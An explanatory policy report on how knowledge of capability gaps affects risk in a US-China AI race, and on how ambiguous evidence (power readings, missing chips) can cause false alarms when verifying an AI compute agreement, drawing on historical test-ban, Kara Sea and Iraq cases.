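Solving the model's equations for the same two gaps shows what decisiveness changes when both states know the gap.

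| Decisiveness (m) | Risk in a near tie (gap 0.09) | Risk with a wide gap (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 6% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 10 | 77% | 18% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 0% |

As decisiveness falls, near ties become safer because cutting corners adds less to the chance of winning. But wide gaps are no longer perfectly safe, because a follower that takes few precautions sometimes wins by luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, over all possible capability gaps, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their simulation with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, public knowledge was riskier only when the decisiveness parameter, m, was above about 6.

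They expect decisiveness to be low while nobody knows which research will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb. By this reasoning, openness helps early in a race and may do harm near the end. But officials cannot measure decisiveness, and AI research mixes predictable gains from more computing power with unforeseen new methods.

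The historical examples are less persuasive than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues present Sputnik as a case of open knowledge speeding up a close race, and the missile gap as a case of secrecy leading a state that thought it was behind to take risks. But during the missile gap, American officials held a false belief about Soviet forces, whereas states in the model can lack information but never hold false beliefs. Most of the American missile buildup also came after officials had learned the truth.

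The formula for the leader's safety level can still show how misjudging the gap would affect the risk of disaster. A leader that is 0.9 ahead but thinks the gap is 0.09 will needlessly accept a 90% risk, so correcting its overestimate of the follower would reduce that risk. A leader that is only 0.09 ahead but thinks it is far ahead will take every precaution. A follower that knew this could win with a safety level just below 0.91, at a risk of about 9%. Correcting the leader's mistake would raise the risk to 90%, but the leader's government would still want the correction because it would otherwise lose the race.

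### When a laggard gambles

In a race between two states, the one that is behind may be more dangerous. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. Each state moves through three levels of knowledge, and at the top level it can use the technology without risk. Below that level, it can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

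In one example, the most powerful version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and the weaker one has a 1% chance. A laggard at the lowest level has no weaker version to deploy, so it must accept the 11% risk or wait. If it catches up, it can deploy something as capable as its old technology with a 1% risk.

The laggard gambles if enmity is high and its existing technology has a reasonable chance of winning, and the overall risk then falls as the laggard catches up. If enmity is moderate or its technology is too weak, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. The risk is often lowest when the laggard has almost no chance of winning.

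In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a near tie can therefore be safer than a moderate gap, whereas in the earlier models a near tie is the worst case when the race is highly decisive. The models differ because in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a state that catches up also learns to use the technology more safely. A Chinese developer that catches up by training on an American model's answers may not, since it could gain the abilities without learning how to control them.

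Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In an example with low enmity, states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk is below about 17%, but hold back from it if the risk is above about 20%. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would make each use safer, but could make a disaster more likely overall because states would no longer hold back. At high enmity, states may deploy the technology anyway, in which case making it safer reduces the overall risk of disaster.

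### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

Rivals can also trade information. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another working paper, considers a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares one older discovery for every new one the leader makes. If either side cheats, the race resumes. Under the deal, the leader is sure to reach "transformative AI" first, the laggard gets useful knowledge without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

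The deal may work only if the gap is the right size. In Stafford and Trager's main example, both sides keep the deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the leader is three or more ahead, it stops sharing because it no longer fears a race. This pattern, which they call the Goldilocks effect, occurs when the stakes of transformative AI are high and the benefits of ordinary AI progress are moderate. If those benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up the race. If they are very large, no gap prevents a race.

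In some cases, paying the laggard money is less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. The gap would keep growing while the laggard made no progress, until the leader could safely stop paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a new race.

Under a deal to hold back, information about the other side's behaviour reduces the danger, because each side needs some way to notice cheating. But Stafford and Trager found that a deal can survive even if the leader cannot see the laggard's secret research, provided that transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are costly enough. They attribute the harm that information does in *Racing to the Precipice* partly to the paper's assumption that teams know exactly what they must do to beat each other, which is not yet true of AI.

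One precedent for trading shared technology for restraint is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a draft that only restricted them, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared. But alliances also helped limit the number, and some studies have found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. A similar trade in AI carries the same danger, because the discoveries the leader shares would also help the laggard if it resumed racing.

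### A narrowing gap between the United States and China

Most estimates put the American lead at three to nine months. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a lead of that size could be a near tie or a wide gap, depending on how much time a developer could save by cutting safety. Suppose dropping every precaution would save a year, enmity is 0.9, and the race is fully decisive. A nine-month lead is then a gap of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 17%. The risk is 44% with a six-month lead and 72% with a three-month lead. But if dropping every precaution would save only three months, a three-month lead would be enough for complete safety.

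These percentages show why even accurate news that China is catching up could be dangerous, though they are not forecasts. They also show that officials who want to know how much pressure their developers are under should ask how long safety work takes, as well as how far behind the rival is.

There is some experimental evidence that falling behind makes people take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe move that advanced them one step and an unsafe one that advanced them 1.5 steps. Participants chose the unsafe move more often when they were behind and when their opponent had just chosen it. These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the preregistered predictions had failed. The unsafe move also endangered only the player who made it, whereas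 an AI disaster could harm both countries.

A narrowing gap would also give the United States more reason to offer a deal like the one in *The IAEA Solution*, but it would give China less reason to accept. If Chinese developers can already learn from American models without permission, the United States also has less to offer in return for restraint.

Secrecy could not restore the ignorance that makes a race safer in the theoretical models, because American officials can already test many of the best Chinese AI systems. A planner who assumes the worst would make high estimates of what the rest can do.

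### What the models leave out

States in *Racing to the Precipice* and its successor cannot check or limit each other's safety levels. If they could, knowing about a near tie would do much less harm. In the example with a gap of 0.09, the leader's expected payoff is 0.1 and the follower's is 0.01. If each could verify that the other was taking every precaution, the leader would win safely and both payoffs would be ten times higher, at 1 and 0.1.

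Those models also have a single round, so nobody can respond to what a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies adjust their speed continuously. They found that a slowdown is harder to sustain if the companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that breaks the agreement can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The size of the gap between rivals matters to an agreement for the same reason. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that the leader has time to respond to a rival's breakout, because the rival must first catch up.

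Even information about whether a rival has stopped can sometimes do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which each company can stop permanently but the other finds out only after a delay. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster, because neither expects the other to follow in time if it stops. When trust is moderate, shortening the delay can at first make matters worse, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes stable again.

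Evidence about the danger itself, unlike evidence about a rival, can make a race safer by lowering enmity. Enmity in these models is a measure of how bad losing the race is relative to a disaster, so it falls if a disaster looks worse. If new evidence doubles the difference in value between winning and a disaster, while losing to the rival remains as bad as before, enmity drops from 0.9 to 0.45. With a six-month lead and a year to gain from dropping precautions, the risk then falls from 44% to zero. The follower has to believe the evidence too, because the leader cuts safety only to stop the follower from overtaking it by taking fewer precautions.

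*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a disaster harms every player equally, whether that player waits or deploys, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision. That would be right if waiting didn't make a disaster less likely. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, slowing down reduces the risk, and racing is no longer stable when the danger is high enough.

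In all these models, the losing side accepts defeat. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes recurring patterns in 43 role-playing games about an AI race. The losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system, and players commonly stole AI models and deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down. The games' organisers were working from memory, and players do not suffer the consequences of a real war. But if a losing government might attack, a wide and well-known gap could be much more dangerous than it is in these models.

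## How ambiguous evidence produces false alarms of cheating

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would have to judge whether the other was complying, often from ambiguous evidence. A false alarm occurs when one side reads such evidence as cheating even though the other has complied. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one such limit, a cap on the computing used to train a model. The parties would check compliance by tracking AI chips and their use.

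### Signs with innocent explanations

A company might release a model that looks too good for the amount of computing the cap allows. It may have trained the model in secret, but it may also have found a better method, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, or trained on a stronger model's answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

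*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure they stay there. If chips are missing, the owner may have moved them to a hidden site, but they may also have broken, been sent for repair or been left out of badly kept records.

A jump in a data centre's power use is also ambiguous. The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on its voltage and on the format and values of the numbers it processes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham showed in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that a small number of high-energy operations can therefore produce exactly the same power reading as a large number of low-energy ones.

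Inspectors who know a data centre is busy must still find out whether it is training a model or serving users. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy by measuring a single chip's current. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second, which gives the power use a regular rhythm. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, warn that some innocent work, such as running a model on a large batch of test questions, may have a similar rhythm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that training and ordinary use may become harder to tell apart as they converge.

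Inspectors' mistakes can also cause false alarms. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that learns from recordings what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. If inspectors made the same omission in practice, an operator would look guilty for leaving a chip idle.

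### What an alarm is worth

How much an alarm should change an official's mind depends on three numbers. The detection rate, d, is the chance of an alarm if the rival is cheating. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance of an alarm if it is not. The prior, p, is the chance of cheating that the official believed in beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the rival is cheating, given an alarm, is:

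dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a method of monitoring one site has an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate over a year. A dove puts the chance that the rival is cheating there at 5%, and a hawk puts it at 30%.

| | Before | After a year with no alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 5% | 1% | 30% | 77% |
| Hawk | 30% | 9% | 77% | 96% |

After one alarm, the dove still thinks the rival is probably innocent and the hawk thinks it is probably guilty, though both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. If the trust threshold is 0.33, as in the earlier example where racing risked loss of control, the dove should keep holding back and the hawk should race. If the threshold is 0.92, as in the example where falling behind meant subordination, one alarm is enough to make even the dove race.

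Hawks and doves may also disagree about how often the monitoring gives false alarms. If the hawk thinks the false-alarm rate is 2%, one alarm will raise the hawk's estimate of the chance of cheating to 94%. If the dove thinks the rate is 30%, the dove's estimate will rise only to 12%. Testing the equipment on work that both sides know to be innocent could settle this disagreement, though not the one about the rival's intentions. Such tests have barely begun for whole data centres. Kimpson and colleagues studied data-centre power and detected at least 96% of five-minute periods of undisguised training with a 1% false-alarm rate, but they used simulated data, so the rate at a real facility is unknown.

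### Many sites and many readings

The chance of a false alarm rises with the number of sites. If a country has ten sites, each with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so an honest country would probably face an accusation in the first year.

With these rates, an alarm at exactly one of the ten sites is no evidence that the country is cheating, because it is as likely if the country cheats at one site as if it cheats at none (39% in both cases). Inspectors can still use the alarm to decide where to look first. If the country is cheating at one site, there is an 80% chance that it is the site with the alarm.

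One remedy is to require two independent signals from the same site, such as unusual power use and missing chips. If each signal has the same false-alarm and detection rates as before, requiring both cuts the false-alarm rate at each site to 1% and the chance of a false alarm somewhere to about 10%, but it also cuts detection at a cheating site to 64%. The last two columns of the table show the probability of cheating that a dove and a hawk should each assign after at least one alarm, assuming that a cheat would use only one site and that their priors now apply to the whole country.

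| Rule | False alarm at any of ten sites | Detection at a cheating site | Dove (5% before) | Hawk (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 65% | 80% | 7% | 38% |
| Two signals | 10% | 64% | 27% | 75% |

This remedy works less well if one innocent event can set off both signals. If ordinary work triggers both at each site in 5% of years, the chance of a false alarm across ten sites in a given year is at least 40%. Two power meters would often give the same false signal. Unrelated kinds of evidence are safer. For example, a surge in demand from users would raise power use but wouldn't cause chips to go missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several kinds of evidence, including satellite images, suppliers' records and cameras.

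Taking frequent readings causes the same problem as monitoring many sites. A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute reading would mean about 1,050 false alarms a year at one facility. Kimpson and colleagues avoided this by combining readings into one judgement about a whole training run, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. If inspectors restarted this test every day, they would still have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Kimpson's monitor, which watched a single chip, raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

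### Punishing signals when nobody has cheated

Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) studies how a group can keep an agreement when its members can't see one another's actions. In the model, companies in a cartel agree to produce less so that prices stay high. Each company sees the market price but not what the others produce. A low price could mean that one of them has secretly produced more, or only that customers are buying less.

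The companies agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they go back to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the agreement. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and everybody knows it, yet weak demand still sets off occasional price wars. The companies have to carry out these price wars because if they ignored low prices, each could gain by secretly producing more. Green and Porter thought the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fitted their model. In an example based roughly on estimates for that industry, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

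The same reasoning applies to an AI agreement if each side would gain by cheating. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which a year of mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 12, mutual racing 1 and lone restraint 0. Suppose that after any alarm both sides race for N years and then resume restraint. If each year counts for a fraction β as much as the year before, and f is the yearly false-alarm rate, the average yearly payoff when nobody cheats is:

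1 + 9(1 − β) / (1 − β + f(β − β^(N+1)))

The table uses an 80% detection rate, a 10% false-alarm rate and a β of 0.9. The last column gives the total gain or loss from cheating for one year.

| Response to an alarm | Average yearly payoff if nobody cheats | Gain from cheating for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 10.0 | +2.0 |
| Race for one year | 9.3 | −3.2 |
| Race for five years | 7.6 | −15.0 |
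| Race for good | 5.7 | −27.8 |

If both sides ignore alarms, each side gains by cheating and the agreement will not last. If they respond to the first alarm by racing permanently, nobody cheats, but there is only a 35% chance that restraint survives ten years. Permanent punishment would do no harm if there were no false alarms, because nobody would ever have to carry it out. When false alarms do occur, the best punishment lasts just long enough to deter cheating.

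Too many false alarms also weaken deterrence. When one signal from any of ten sites is enough to raise an alarm, the chance of an alarm is 65% if the rival is honest and 92% if it cheats at one site. Since an honest rival will probably be punished anyway, it has less to lose by cheating. Punishment races of one or two years no longer deter it, and with three-year races the average payoff is only 4.5. If the two sides require two signals instead, they catch less cheating, but a one-year race is enough to deter it and the average payoff is 9.3.

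Deterrence can work even when most cheating would go unnoticed. In one example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough to deter cheating at the start of a pause. But the model assumes every finding of cheating is true. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which studies agreements that collapse after an alarm, says its main result does not cover false alarms either.

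The cartel model leaves out the disagreement between hawks and doves. Its companies never suspect one another, because they all know that only weak demand lowers the price. Governments would be less sure that an alarm was false, so it could destroy their trust as well as start a punishment. If both sides were certain that they were in an assurance game, where neither gains by cheating on a partner that holds back, they could safely ignore alarms, but neither can be certain of the other's payoffs.

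A year of AI racing is also harder to undo than a price war. Companies can return to their old prices after a price war, but rivals that stop racing keep the more powerful systems they have built, and one of them may have gained a decisive advantage or lost control of its AI. A full race is therefore a poor punishment if a milder one would deter cheating.

### Graduated and forgiving responses

A graduated response starts with small steps and becomes harsher as the evidence grows stronger. A government might first ask for an explanation, then demand an inspection, then resume part of its own programme. Green and Porter mention a simple version, in which companies would fight a longer price war the further the price had fallen.

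In *green porter model and aps1986*, yyasuda (2010) quotes the economist David Pearce, who explained that punishing a wide range of signals mildly is generally less efficient than punishing only strong evidence harshly. Weak signals are worse at separating good behaviour from bad, so more of the punishment falls on the innocent. For AI, this is a reason not to impose small sanctions after every odd power reading.

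Pearce's objection applies to punishments, but the early steps of a graduated response can instead gather more evidence. Suppose that inspectors find proof in 90% of real breaches and wrongly report a breach at 5% of innocent sites. If they find nothing after an alarm, the dove's estimate falls from 30% to 4% and the hawk's from 77% to 27%, close to their estimates before the alarm. If they report a breach, the estimates rise to 88% and 98%, so the two officials largely agree.

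A forgiving response ignores some alarms or ends the punishment after a fixed time, as the cartel does. Suppose a government responds only when a site raises alarms two years in a row. An honest rival has a 1% chance of triggering a response in any two years, and one that cheats in both years has a 64% chance. But a rival that cheats for one year and then stops has only an 8% chance. Forgiveness is therefore safer when one year of cheating gains a rival little.

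### Why an innocent country may refuse inspection

Inspectors can clear an innocent country only if it lets them in. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why it might refuse. They studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons and asked how easily an observer can tell each one's military uses from its civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it, which they call integration. If the uses look alike, detecting cheating requires closer monitoring. If the technology is highly integrated, inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Technologies with both problems fall into a "dead zone" where arms control nearly always fails.

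Anti-satellite weapons are one example of this problem. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban that covered the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites. Bad relations between the superpowers also hurt the talks, but the talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the two governments signed a missile treaty during the same period.

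Nuclear technology has only one of the two problems. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but nuclear facilities are largely separate from the rest of the armed forces and economy, so countries have accepted intrusive inspections. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

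Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They write mainly about military AI, and their conclusion is probably too pessimistic for a cap on training. Inspectors checking a cap would not have to tell military from civilian models, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that the computing hardware behind large-scale AI can be detected and measured. But inspectors would still have to tell training from ordinary service to users, in data centres full of commercial and perhaps military secrets. An innocent company might turn them away to protect its methods, and the rival government could easily take the refusal as proof of guilt.

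For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with them instead of what they build, for example by banning certain cyberattacks. They acknowledge that others can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but not for a secret project that could give its owner a decisive advantage.

### Whether there is time to investigate

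AI may advance too fast for a careful response. While one government asks questions and arranges inspections, a rival that really is cheating can use the time to catch up or pull ahead.

*Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how long a country that secretly breaks a pause would need to catch up with the leader. In its main example, two countries pause while the follower is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes at once, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to learn from a leader that is standing still. If it resumes a year into the pause, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The time falls because the follower keeps adding computing power during the pause, even though the visible gap stays the same. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months even if it resumed at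 the start of the pause.

Suppose the leader takes three months to notice the breach, one to hear the rival's explanation, two to inspect and one to restart its own programme. With a total of seven months, it would respond in time after one year of the pause but too late after two. The leader could save three months by skipping the explanation and the inspection, but then it would restart after every false alarm.

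The two sides could save time by agreeing beforehand on who may inspect what and how quickly. They could also limit new chips. In this model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a freeze on computing power would stop it from shrinking.

Neither measure helps much if the rivals start out even, since a secret advance would put the cheater ahead immediately. The other side would still have time to investigate if a small lead took many months to become decisive, but if it took only weeks, even a correct alarm might come too late.

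## How past disputes over ambiguous compliance evidence were handled

From 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they were observing a limit on underground nuclear tests. For most of the next 14 years, American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking it, largely because of a mistake about geology. Another dispute over unclear evidence was settled quietly, and a third ended in war.

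### Measuring a nuclear test from far away

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American analysts had to estimate Soviet yields from abroad, by a method described by van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*. An explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior by compressing the rock. Analysts average the readings from many stations into a magnitude, m, and convert it into a yield by comparison with past explosions of known size. For large explosions in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this conversion, with the yield Y in kilotons:

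log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95

After 1976, the largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan reached magnitude 6.2. Under the formula, that magnitude corresponds to a yield of 631 kilotons, more than four times the limit.

But the hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the cooler rock beneath Semipalatinsk absorbs less, so the same explosion has a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk. Evernden and Marsh put the difference at 0.45, which analysts should subtract from the Semipalatinsk magnitude before using the formula. With the corrected magnitude of 5.75, the yield falls to 173 kilotons, because 1.25 × 5.75 − 4.95 is about 2.24, the logarithm of 173.

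The table shows how much depends on the correction. The last column assumes that 0.45 is right.

| Correction subtracted | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 | Estimate for a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 631 | 548 |
| 0.20 | 355 | 308 |
| 0.35 | 230 | 200 |
| 0.45 | 173 | 150 |

Evernden and Marsh thought details of the rock or slight errors in the formula might explain why the estimated yields of the largest tests still exceeded 150 kilotons. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, later fitted a curve to explosions of known yield from several countries and adjusted it for the geology of the Soviet site. On that curve, magnitude 6.2 corresponds to about 150 kilotons.

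The United States had an early warning of the problem. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also transmits seismic waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

Inspectors could make a similar mistake with AI if they estimated a data centre's computing from its electricity use. If they assumed that Chinese chips were as efficient as American ones, but the Chinese chips needed twice the energy per operation, their estimate would be twice the true figure.

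### How a cautious correction became an accusation

When the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests took effect in April 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed that the estimates needed a correction for geology. They recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

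Evernden and Marsh give the official correction as 0.2. By their figures, it made a legal 150-kiloton test look like a 308-kiloton one, and any Soviet test above about 73 kilotons would have seemed to break the treaty. The reviewers had built a worst-case estimate into the measurement, so officials who saw only the resulting yields were unlikely to notice it.

From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact. According to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*, people who believed the Soviets were cheating claimed that Soviet tests had yields of 260 to 800 kilotons. But the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had concluded internally that there was no evidence of cheating.

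Officials also misused the random error in the estimates. P-wave estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or lower, and an equal chance of being measured above 600, so a government that wanted to cheat could not count on the error to help it.

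In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency treated a lack of proof that the Soviet Union was complying as evidence of violations. Asked to explain the charge, he said that violations were likely because the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

Better methods already existed. Surface waves, which the hot rock under Nevada hardly affects, gave estimates of Soviet yields that were a quarter to a third of those from uncorrected P waves. Analysts could also have combined several kinds of wave. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that combining three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, would give an estimate accurate to a factor of 1.5.

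The treaty itself contained a remedy. Once it was ratified, each side would give the other the yields of two past tests from each testing area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted the measurements, and the data that might have reassured them stayed secret until June 1988. Van der Vink and Paine think that officials in the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated the doubts because they feared that a verifiable limit would lead to a complete ban. (Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured one.)

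### The joint experiment of 1988

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and they calculate the yield from how fast it shortens. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its tests at close range.

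Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, used data from distant seismic stations to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet test. The American team measured 115 kilotons and the Soviet team 122, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Sykes.

CORRTEX put the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The State Department declared that the test complied, and an American ambassador said neither side had a problem with it. This was reasonable, since CORRTEX was accurate only to within a factor of about 1.3. The US government had been less lenient about Soviet tests that seemed to exceed the limit.

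The experiment showed that distant stations could measure Soviet tests well once analysts allowed for the geology, but it could not prove that every earlier test had been legal. Sykes estimated five Soviet tests between 1976 and 1988 at 157 to 170 kilotons. All five estimates were consistent with compliance but could not rule out a breach of 10% or less. The treaty tolerated one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, so a doubt of this size did not have to block an agreement.

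In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling Soviet breaches "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the joint experiments led to ratification that December.

### The Kara Sea tremor

On 16 August 1997 seismic stations recorded a magnitude 3.5 tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia had its nuclear test site. Russia and the United States had signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests the year before, but neither had ratified it. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) reported that American intelligence was already suspicious. Satellite photographs showed test equipment going into the ground, and one analyst called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for past tests.

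Within about an hour, an international data centre in Virginia had placed the tremor more than 60 miles from the island. American specialists threw out the readings from two stations they considered badly calibrated, and decided that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The CIA's alert to policymakers on 18 August left out this uncertainty, placing the event at the test site and giving the coordinates of an old Russian test. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and Moscow denied the charge and demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL.

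Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the event was offshore. By early September the American specialists agreed, and saw no link with the activity on the island. But in October a National Security Council official still thought the event "more likely than not explosive". Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) reported that the event was 130 kilometres from the site and that Washington took over two months to rule out a nuclear test. An outside panel finally concluded that the event was "almost certainly" not nuclear, according to the CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997).

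The event was probably an earthquake. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, noted that the sea there is about 400 metres deep, so a hidden test would have needed a vast drilling operation. A smaller tremor followed about four hours later, as often happens after earthquakes, and the mix of waves looked like an earthquake's. Ringdal and Kremenetskaya (1999), in *Observed Characteristics of Regional Seismic Phases and Implications for P/S Discrimination*, were less sure. They found that the mix of waves varied widely even between two mining explosions, and that the first tremor had occurred almost exactly on the minute, which could suggest it was man-made. But they had no doubt that it happened at sea.

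The tremor's location was enough to show that it was separate from the activity at the test site, even if its cause remained uncertain. According to the Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime*, Russia said the activity consisted of permitted "subcritical" experiments, similar to those the United States was conducting in Nevada. The Clinton administration had earlier rejected a suggestion that international observers watch the American experiments.

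A false finding could have done lasting damage, because the American law against further tests depended partly on Russia's continued restraint. The White House said the episode showed why the treaty was needed, since the treaty would allow consultations and on-site inspections once in force. Others argued that it showed nobody could verify the treaty.

### Iraq's missing records

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq hid some of them, then secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden without keeping complete records. It did not admit to having made biological weapons until 1995. Inspectors therefore had good reason to distrust Iraq, and Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence that could have confirmed its true statements.

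In January 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council about an Iraqi air force document suggesting that Iraq had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Those 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, which Blix described as unaccounted for. In February he warned against jumping to the conclusion that missing weapons still existed.

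In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and probably at least 100 tonnes of chemical agent. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons programmes, and had often explained missing evidence as Iraqi deception. The analysts also saw more suspicious truck movements in satellite images, perhaps partly because American satellites were photographing the sites more often.

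UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. In March 2003 their head, Hans Blix, said they needed months more, but the United States and its allies invaded that month. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that production had resumed. Saddam Hussein had a reason to leave some doubt, because he wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. Historians disagree about how much the intelligence caused the war, since some American officials wanted to remove him anyway.

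### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to handle questions about their first agreements on nuclear missiles and missile defences. Delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. One side would describe what it had seen, and the other would explain it, supply more information or change what it was doing.

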